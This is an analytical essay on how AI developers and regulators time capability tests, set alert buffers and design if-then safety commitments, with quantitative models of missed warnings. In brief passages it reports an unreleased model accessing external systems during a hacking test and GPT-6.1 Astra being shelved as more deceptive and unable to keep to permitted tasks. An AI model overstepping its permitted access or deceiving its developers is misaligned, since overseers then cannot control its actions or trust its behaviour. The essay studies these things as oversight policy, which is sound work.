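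The original rule had been hard to follow. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its latest tests had finished three days late and that some had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. In one domain, staff had relied on rough predictions rather than designing the tests to establish a sixfold buffer. Anthropic thought this posed minimal risk while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale. But OpenAI had released o1 a month before this review, and the roughly tenfold gain from reasoning training was larger than the sixfold buffer.

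### Reports in place of compute triggers

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4, in force since July, has no compute trigger. The company must publish a risk report every three to six months, with test results for each model it covers. The report covers all publicly released models and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks than earlier models, either from automated research or from pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Each report describes the situation on a chosen date up to 30 days before publication.

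Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has analysed publicly. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of the two kinds just mentioned.

The 30 days start when Anthropic makes that determination, and the policy sets no deadline for making it. If staff don't recognise a jump, the fallback is the next regular report. A model that enters internal use the day after one report's coverage date might not appear in a report for seven months.

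SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) dates Anthropic's latest report to 14 August. Anthropic revealed in the report that it had an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5. The report described the company's models as of 15 July, so its information was 30 days old at publication.

### Google's alert thresholds

Google has also moved away from fixed intervals. Under its first framework, published in May 2024, it aimed to test its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Under the 2026 version, Google fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company, though it may skip this for low-risk releases, such as those limited to a few trusted testers.

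For later versions of the same model, staff typically run a shorter check after each round of post-training. They look at characteristics such as the model's size and general benchmark scores. A full assessment follows only if the model has improved materially and the improvement could undermine the earlier case for accepting its risks.

This shorter check suits ideas that developers apply after the main training, because it doesn't depend on how much compute they used. But it relies on general benchmarks, which may hardly change when an idea improves one dangerous skill. Google may add quick tests of the dangerous skills, but the framework doesn't require them.

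Google sets its alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels to flag that a model may reach one before the next full assessment. To choose the gap, staff have to guess how much progress will happen by then. Under the old rule they needed to look only three months ahead, but releases now trigger full assessments, so staff also have to guess when the next release will be.

The system worked as intended for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. The model reached the alert threshold for hacking but not the critical level. Google thought revisions over the next few months might reach the critical level, so it sped up its work on safeguards. Google therefore expected an alert to give roughly a few months' notice when progress was gradual.

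Google can widen the buffer if progress speeds up, but it can also narrow it. If a model sets off an alert but still seems far from the critical level, Google's response may include moving the alert threshold. This is sensible after a false alarm, but if staff have misjudged the distance to the critical level, it removes the protection against their mistake.

### OpenAI's triggers

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. The current version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has a broader trigger that relies more on judgement. It covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of crossing a capability threshold for which the company has not already prepared safeguards. Examples include models intended for release, important agents that only staff use, and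 updates with unexpectedly large gains. However, no one can know that an update's gains are unexpectedly large until someone has measured them.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capability, and also during development for one with "Critical" capability. Testing just before release is therefore too late for the Critical level.

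OpenAI first designated a model Critical on 1 September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that level in hacking. The company had already decided to revise its rules. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during an internal hacking test. OpenAI tightened its controls, paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began preparing another version of the framework.

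In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This would add a check at the stage of training where the gains from reasoning arise. OpenAI was still developing a framework to formalize this practice.

### The EU Code and California's SB 53

Company frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* from GovAI. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show they comply with the AI Act. Signatories to its safety chapter must fully assess a model's risks before putting it on the market. They must also define trigger points for lighter tests throughout the model's life. Those points can depend on time, training compute, the stage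 of development, or changes in who can use the model and with what tools.

The Code also requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model above the highest risk tier that any of their models has reached, and to explain their assumptions and uncertainties. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution. A distribution can include the chance that a large algorithmic idea arrives early, which a single date extrapolated from a trend leaves out.

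California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, leaves the testing schedule to each company but explicitly covers internal use. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The framework must also explain how the developer reviews those assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of these internal risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. OpenAI (2026) responded to both the Code and the California law with a single document, its Frontier Governance Framework, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its own practice.

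Both sets of rules use training compute to determine which models they cover. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, and California's threshold is 10^26 FLOP. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model. At the MIT estimate of 2.1-fold a year, the requirement falls tenfold in about three years, and a single idea that made training ten times more efficient could have the same effect at once. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for US legislation, but accepted that dangerous models may come to need less compute and that a capability-based threshold may then make sense. The largest developers would remain above all of these thresholds, so the gap in coverage matters mainly for smaller developers.

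### How each rule would treat a sudden gain

The table shows what would happen if an idea suddenly made a model equivalent to one trained with ten times the compute.

| Rule | Main triggers | Response to a sudden tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Fourfold effective compute, and every 3 months | Immediate test if staff measure the gain, otherwise within 3 months |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Fourfold effective compute, or 6 months of post-training improvements | Immediate test if staff measure the gain, otherwise within about 6 months |
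| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Report every 3 to 6 months, with extra analyses for riskier models | Analysis within 30 days of staff recognising a significantly greater risk, otherwise in a later report |
| Google, 2026 | First external release, or a material change in a later version | Full assessment before a new model's release, or sooner if a check reveals the gain |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Deployments that might cross a new threshold | Test if staff think the gain might be large enough |
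| EU Code | Market release, and trigger points that the company chooses | Depends on those trigger points |
| SB 53 | The company's own framework | Depends on that framework |

Of the triggers discussed here, only effective compute counts an algorithmic gain in proportion to its size, but someone has to estimate the gain first. For example, the gain from the Chinchilla rule would have looked far too small at 10^20 FLOP to set off the fourfold trigger, but at 10^24 FLOP it equaled more than two fourfold increases in effective compute. Staff who relied on the small-scale test would have kept to the old testing schedule in good faith.

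Counting only the computing power used is easier, but it misses the gain from algorithmic ideas. A developer that did this for the first reasoning models would probably have recorded growth of less than 1.2 times instead of about tenfold.

Tests before release also come after internal use has begun. Internal use of Mythos Preview began six weeks before its announcement. Such a delay matters less if the danger is a novice using the model to make a weapon, because few people have access before release. It matters much more if the danger comes from the model's own actions or from faster AI research, since both can begin with internal use.

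If a model has reached a critical level in AI research, Google requires approval before staff use it for high-risk internal work, such as automating that research. But Google requires the full assessment that would show whether a model has reached that level only before external release. Staff may find out sooner from how quickly their own research is going. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review process before internal deployment, which addresses this gap more directly.

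A company may also stop releasing models. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). During such a pause, a rule tied only to release would require no new tests, however capable the internal models became. Anthropic's regular risk reports would still be due. The company has also begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to employees' (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). These evaluators might notice a jump in an internal model's capabilities before a report is due.

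### Shorter intervals and wider buffers

Anthropic's 2023 rule specifies a buffer and a test interval, so the random-arrival model can show what each contributes. The model can take its pace of progress from an example in a footnote to version 3.4, in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year. Effective compute then grows ninefold a year, close to the MIT estimate of 8.6.

Assume that compute grows steadily, that all algorithmic progress comes from ideas that take effect at once, and that the system was just below the alert threshold at the last test. Assume also that nobody measures an idea's gain before the next scheduled test. If each idea gives a tenfold gain, threefold annual growth requires an average of ln 3 / ln 10, or 0.48, ideas a year, which is about one every two years. If each idea gives a 1.2-fold gain, the same growth requires about six a year.

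In three months, compute grows by a factor of 3^0.25, or 1.32. This leaves a factor of about 4.6 to cross in the sixfold buffer, so a single tenfold idea is enough. The chance of passing the danger threshold without an alert is therefore

1 − exp(−0.48 × 0.25) ≈ 11%

The table gives the result for other intervals and for a wider buffer.

| Test interval | Buffer | Chance of no alert, tenfold ideas | Chance of no alert, 1.2-fold ideas |
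|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Sixfold | 21% | 3.4% |
| 3 months | Sixfold | 11% | 0.003% |
| 1 month | Sixfold | 3.9% | Negligible |
| 6 months | Twentyfold | 2.4% | Under 0.001% |
| 3 months | Twentyfold | 0.7% | Negligible |

With a twentyfold buffer, testing every six months carries less risk from large ideas than testing every month with the original buffer. As in the first illustration, a wider buffer helps against large ideas only if it exceeds a certain size, here a factor of 13 for three-month tests or 17 for six-month tests. The drawback of a twentyfold buffer is that the developer would have to start strengthening safeguards sooner, because at the average pace the alert would come about 16 months before danger instead of 10.

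Testing every six months instead of every three nearly doubles the risk from large ideas if the buffer stays the same. Anthropic's argument for thorough tests still has some force. Six-month tests that never miss detect a crossing after three months on average. Three-month tests would take a month and a half without misses, but each miss adds another three months. If misses are independent, three-month tests that miss more than a third of the time are slower on average than six-month tests that never miss.

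If staff measure a tenfold gain as soon as it takes effect, the fourfold trigger requires them to test immediately instead of six weeks later on average. But the system has already passed the danger threshold by then, so they learn of the danger sooner but get no advance warning. To get advance warning, they would have to measure the idea at several small scales before using it in a full-sized model.

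### Why a human breakthrough does not count

Anthropic's automated-research threshold depends partly on the pace of progress. The company considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if there is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to observe or expect capabilities improving at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. In Anthropic's example, doubling the rate turns ninefold growth a year into 81-fold growth, because two years of progress would fit into one.

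Automated research must also plausibly have caused a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues. An equally large gain from a human idea therefore doesn't count. For example, Mythos Preview had a slope ratio as high as 4.3, but Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research.

Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to detect the start of a feedback loop between AI and AI research. A human discovery can raise capability once without speeding up the next one. In July 2026 the company clarified that the threshold is not met if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, even if progress would be much slower without AI. The two effects might keep canceling out, so there would be no clear reason to expect acceleration.

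This is a reasonable test for a feedback loop, but it provides no warning of other dangers. If human ideas double the pace of progress, a model will cross the buffer below a biological-weapons threshold in half the time, just as it would if AI had caused the acceleration. Anthropic would have to detect the crossing through its separate assessments of biological risk, and version 3.4 doesn't require these to become more frequent when progress speeds up. The policy suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research may be sensible.

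Deciding whether the threshold has been met can also take a long time. In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of Anthropic's report, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not yet been crossed. METR's later estimate for Anthropic was far too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

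In a stock-market filing on 2 November, Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. Four days later, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic declared that the threshold had been met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It did not think that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, met the threshold by itself, but called that assessment uncertain. If Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, the declaration came almost four months late.

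Anthropic counts acceleration that it expects, so it can act before benchmarks confirm the change. Google's nearest equivalent applies only after AI has substantially accelerated progress, so any advance warning has to come from the lower alert threshold. But expectations are harder for outsiders to check than test results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Zinner notes that the withheld material included forecasts for future models. The public therefore knows that Anthropic expects dramatic acceleration, but not how much or how soon.

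## If-then commitments when notice is short

In an if-then commitment, a developer decides in advance how it will respond to a warning. Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea in 2023 and described a full design in the 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper mentioned at the start. He joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led a rewrite of its policy that dropped a central part of that design.

### Karnofsky's design

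A *tripwire capability* is one that would make a catastrophe much more likely without new safeguards, so it corresponds to a danger threshold. If tests show that a model is getting close to having this capability and the promised safeguards are not ready, the developer delays release or stops development until they are ready.

In Karnofsky's main example, the tripwire is a model's ability to coach someone through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage. He imagines a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no relevant expertise. A model has this ability if its advice would give that person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%.

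The developer must then make sure that even determined users reliably fail to get such advice. It must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, well enough that terrorists are very unlikely to steal them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the model's training to refuse. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even store it. In practice, it would have to stop development when the warning signs appear, before it has built such a model.

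Nobody can run the most informative experiment, in which novices would try to build a real weapon. Karnofsky suggests having them do equally difficult laboratory work with a harmless substitute. A human expert could also stand in for the model and advise novices by text, which would show where they most need help. Testers could turn those conversations into quick questions for real models. The easiest tests to run ask models about chemistry and biology. A model that fails them is probably far from the tripwire, but passing them doesn't show that a model is close to it.

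*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) adds a backstop in case capabilities advance rapidly. Developers would design the hardest test that anyone could run within about a year, such as having the model coach an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. If a model passed, no practical test could show that it lacked the capability, so the developer should act as if it had crossed the tripwire. Such a test can settle a dispute about whether a model is dangerous, but it is slow and gives little notice.

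### How long safeguards take

If-then commitments rely on warning signs appearing early enough for the developer either to finish the safeguards or to stop. Finishing them requires the warning time W to exceed the response time R. Stopping requires only that W is positive, because a pause gives the developer as much time as it needs. But a pause holds back only the developer's own models, so a rival that keeps going may reach the capability first.

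Karnofsky's criteria for choosing tripwires make this assumption more important. He would reserve if-then commitments for dangers whose safeguards are expensive or need long preparation, since developers can adopt quick, inexpensive safeguards as soon as a risk seems at all plausible. The commitments therefore apply mainly where R is long.

Anthropic's experience is the best evidence of how long safeguards take to put in place. The company promised stronger safeguards against weapons advice in September 2023 and activated them in May 2025, 20 months later. The activation date depended partly on when its models seemed to need them, so an emergency effort might have been faster. But Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes work that involved much of the company. Staff had to build filters into live systems, keep running costs low, deal with customers whom the filters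 blocked by mistake, and get partners that serve Anthropic's models to use the same filters.

Security takes longer to put in place. In February 2026, Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would need protection from state-backed thieves within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that it would have a similar effect. The research organisation RAND describes its highest security level as "currently not possible" and expects that reaching it will require help from national security agencies.

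Software repairs are much quicker. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on the company's defensive hacking programme, says that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview take two weeks on average to patch.

| Response | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Withholding a finished model from release | Almost none |
| Patching a serious software flaw | Two weeks on average, and then about 45 days for users to update |
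| Safeguards against weapons advice | 20 months from promise to use |
| Security against state-backed theft | More than two years, unless development pauses |

By comparison, Opus 4.6's partial scores gave less than three weeks' notice of Mythos Preview's hacking skills, and Google expected its alert on Gemini 2.5 Pro to give a few months' notice. Neither would have been enough time for the last two responses in the table. The need for strong security also arose in less than two years. On 10 November 2026, less than nine months after Karnofsky's post, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated research. Under the old policy, a very similar threshold would have required protection against states.

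### Why Anthropic withdrew its promise

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It withdrew that promise in February 2026. It still commits to keeping its existing protections against weapons advice, whatever its rivals do. Stronger measures, including security against most states, are now recommendations for the whole industry.

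Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic would still delay a highly capable model if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one.

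In its announcement, Anthropic also cited a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of meeting the highest standards alone. Uncertainty about when a model has crossed a threshold also played a large part, and the company listed it first when summarizing its reasons. Its models had begun to pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though it couldn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

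Karnofsky thinks the original design of if-then commitments wrongly assumed that there would be one recognisable line, early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough to persuade governments to act. He expects a long "grey zone" in which a company can't prove either safety or danger, and thinks a company that paused during it would seem to be raising a false alarm. A large, sudden jump poses a different problem, because it might leave less doubt that a model had crossed the threshold but would also leave less time to act.

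An if-then commitment can also delay the warning it depends on, because it can give staff a reason not to conclude that a model is dangerous. Under the old promise, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down if it had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't believe the company made unreasonable decisions.

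Critics see the change as a broken promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that one of the commitments Anthropic abandoned was a promise not to go ahead if that would be dangerous. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* notes that on the same day, news broke that the US defense secretary was pressing Anthropic to give the military unrestricted use of its models. Karnofsky had been arguing for the change since February 2025, so the pressure probably did not cause the change, although it could have affected the timing.

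According to Engadget, Chris Painter, the director of METR, liked the new emphasis on public risk reports but warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company without fixed limits could accept one small increase in risk after another. He also saw the change as evidence that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities.

GovAI worries that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible sign of danger, while a report that admits high risk but still justifies release would attract far less attention. Other companies modelled their policies on Anthropic's and might now weaken them. The rewrite also removed an early alert by dropping the lower of two thresholds. Under the old policy, a model reached that threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and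 Anthropic then had to argue that it had dealt with the risks.

GovAI nevertheless came to view the change more favourably. Anthropic's promise had always had an escape clause, which the company broadened in the second version. The clause let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. GovAI doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

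Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, though no promise required it to. This is some evidence against the critics' fears. But the pause doesn't cover development, and a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes.

### Safeguards in advance and wider buffers

A developer can respond faster to an alert if it has already built safeguards. Anthropic partly did this in May 2025, when it activated its protections without proof that its models were dangerous. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence of danger, but it considers the burden of these precautions reasonable.

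The main objection to early work is that it may defend against the wrong danger. Karnofsky argued in 2024 that many different dangers call for the same safeguards, such as secure model weights. By 2026 he was less sure, and worried that the effort to protect the weights had drawn attention away from many small, ordinary improvements in security. Staffing is another problem for small companies. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025) mentions a developer with about 30 employees that might have to stop its research and put the whole team to work on security.

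A wider buffer makes the alert come sooner instead. How wide it must be depends on the response time. In the model of Anthropic's 2023 rule, compute triples every year, and ideas that each give a tenfold gain arrive at random about once every two years. The table gives the chance that a system becomes dangerous before the safeguards are ready, assuming the alert goes off exactly when the system reaches the alert threshold.

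| Buffer | Time from alert to danger at the average pace | Three-month response is too late | 20-month response is too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold | 10 months | 11% | 100% |
| Twentyfold | 16 months | 0.7% | 55% |
| Hundredfold | 25 months | 0.7% | 19% |
| Thousandfold | 38 months | 0.03% | 5% |

A sixfold buffer is never enough for a 20-month response, because compute alone grows slightly more than sixfold in that time. Even a hundredfold buffer fails in about one case in five, when two large ideas arrive before the safeguards are finished. For slow responses, a developer would do better to start work early than to rely on any practical buffer.

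Very wide buffers also depend on easy tests, since a model two or three years from danger will fail the hard ones. In biology, Anthropic's models passed the easy tests, but the company still could not tell how close they were to the danger threshold.

### Triggers that do not wait for a finished model

Research findings can trigger an if-then commitment earlier. A developer could promise that whenever small experiments reveal an idea whose advantage grows with model size, it will make a new forecast of dangerous capabilities and have the matching safeguards ready before the next large training run. Warning time would then start with the experiment, making it longer by at least the length of the run, often a month or more.

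The extra experiments would take little compute compared with a large run. But the trigger would miss ideas that look unimportant at small scale, as the Chinchilla rule did. It would also miss changes to training data that improve one dangerous skill. Staff would have a reason to understate an idea's promise if a large estimate delayed their project. Karnofsky felt the same pressure over capability thresholds.

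Painter suggests basing some triggers on how people use a model or on incident reports, because it is becoming hard to devise tasks that models fail. METR built a set of research tasks meant to take an expert eight hours and found that models already did about as well as experts did in their first two hours. Evidence from real use doesn't depend on artificial tests, but it usually comes later than test results, so it works better as a check on other triggers than as an early warning.

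Companies could also notify governments when they begin using a powerful model internally. For Mythos Preview, this would have given officials up to 42 days' notice before the public announcement. That is enough time to patch a typical serious flaw, but not enough for users to install the patch too. Notifying governments puts little burden on a company beyond the risk of leaks. Using the notice well is harder, since a government that can't test the model or protect its own systems gains little from knowing sooner.

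The original proposals included a similar duty. A developer that passed its own limits because a rival was already ahead would tell the authorities that the risk was intolerable and urge them to intervene. Painter adds that the developer could demonstrate the dangerous capability to them. Karnofsky now expects such an announcement to have little effect, because the evidence would probably still be in the grey zone.

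### Staged release and Project Glasswing

Staged release gives defenders a capability before everyone else has it. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in April 2026 through Project Glasswing. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. Anthropic planned to give more than 40 organisations access and committed $100 million in usage credits for the model.

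By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Much of the internet depends on these projects, and volunteers maintain many of them. The table shows that few of the serious flaws had completed the process by then.

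| Serious flaws in open-source software | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | about 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 reported flaws include some that Anthropic passed on unchecked because maintainers had asked for them. The 75 patched flaws leave out repairs that partners such as Mozilla made to their own software. Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, finds it suspicious that so few of the flaws had patches, and objects that Anthropic asks for trust instead of publishing details. Anthropic replies that details would help attackers until users have updated. It also says that most of the flaws were still within the usual 90 days maintainers get before disclosure, and that it had probably missed some patches.

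Even so, some maintainers could not fix flaws as fast as Anthropic reported them, and asked it to slow down. Early access to a model that finds flaws does little for people who lack the time to fix them. Large companies that fix their own code moved faster. Customers of a separate Anthropic product used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes how the programme later shifted its support from finding flaws to reporting them, fixing them and getting the patches to users.

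The head start lasted between one and five months, depending on which version of Mythos Preview is compared. GPT-5.5 matched an early version within four weeks. The stronger version that partners used stayed ahead for longer, but by September OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra, which was clearly better at hacking. Patching a flaw reported on the first day and getting users to update would take about two months, so the head start was long enough for the earliest reports only by the five-month estimate.

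The rise in recorded flaws at large organisations, described earlier, was already visible in April, when the number of serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level. Epoch AI thinks extra spending may explain much of this, since Anthropic had given its partners generous credits and OpenAI was funding a similar effort. A security start-up also claimed that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. But recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program.

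Better models probably contributed too. Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms, so people spent less time checking each finding. Mozilla's tenfold increase also suggests a real improvement, although Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. A fair comparison would give several models the same budget and code, but in June Epoch AI knew of no public test that was hard enough.

Staged release was less useful if spending explains most of the rise. In that case, earlier models could already have found many of the flaws, and well-funded attackers would not have needed to wait for Mythos Preview. Defenders would have got their head start too late to find flaws before attackers could, but still in time to prepare for attackers exploiting them, where the evidence of a jump is much stronger.

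### Restricting an idea

When the danger is a piece of knowledge, the people who discover it may try to keep it secret. OpenAI and Anthropic did this with the weaknesses in internet cryptography described earlier. They told the US government, and the public learned of this only later. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Their joint statement of 5 December did not announce a pause. The companies were instead adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

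The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). She argues that no one can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The near-simultaneous discoveries described earlier support her argument, and the two companies also found these weaknesses separately.

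Secrecy therefore gains only limited time, and how much depends heavily on how many other groups are looking. Suppose each rival group has a 5% chance per month of finding the same weakness. With one such group, the secret has a 70% chance of lasting the seven months or so the companies have allowed for replacing their own encryption. With five groups, the chance falls to 17%.

Pausing research would not slow those rivals, and it could leave defenders unaware of further weaknesses. Continuing the research but restricting the details is easier to justify, provided people use the time to replace the weak systems. However, everyone outside the small group that knows the details can't check how serious the problem is or judge which of their systems to replace first.

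### What a late test can still stop

A test that comes too late to prevent a dangerous model from existing can still prevent its release. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to permitted tasks.

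OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so its customers waited only about a month longer than planned for a new model. This was a real if-then decision with a modest commercial cost, and OpenAI could make it without a forecast. It protected the public from a finished model whose faults the company had found.

Late testing could not protect against anything that happens before release. Like the release-based rules discussed earlier, it does little about the model's own actions or faster AI research, and a thief can steal the weights of a model that never goes on sale.

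### False alarms and lost support

Earlier triggers and wider buffers produce more false alarms, and Karnofsky later made the case against accepting them. If a policy demands a lot of work for little safety, staff may satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. That work also tends to fall to the people who care most about safety, which takes them away from more important problems. A company that raises a false alarm may be ignored the next time. He thought that, in the political climate of early 2026, a company that paused alone would look deluded and make it easier for its rivals to raise money and hire staff.

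This is a strong argument against an early trigger that forces a long pause, but a much weaker one against a trigger that starts cheap or reversible work. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, the larger of the two sums Karnofsky uses in choosing tripwires. A precaution that costs $100 million is worth taking if it lowers the chance of that catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. A pause that costs $10 billion has to lower it by more than 10 percentage points. The costs of the precaution and the pause are invented, but they show why a developer should require stronger evidence for the pause.

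An early alert could therefore prompt a company to test more often, work on safeguards and notify a government confidentially. Withholding a model would require stronger evidence, and stopping development would require even more. Anthropic has already followed this pattern with its safeguards against weapons advice. It activated them while it was unsure, kept selling its models and improved the safeguards as it learned more. Karnofsky regards that work as a partial success and thinks Anthropic would not have achieved it without something very much like the old policy.

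Graduated responses are still not enough when the necessary safeguards are slow to put in place. If a large idea takes a model from the first alert to the danger threshold within weeks, the easier measures will not provide security against a state, and the developer must either stop or accept the risk. Karnofsky agrees that stopping unilaterally could sometimes be right, but doubts that anyone can specify those circumstances in advance.
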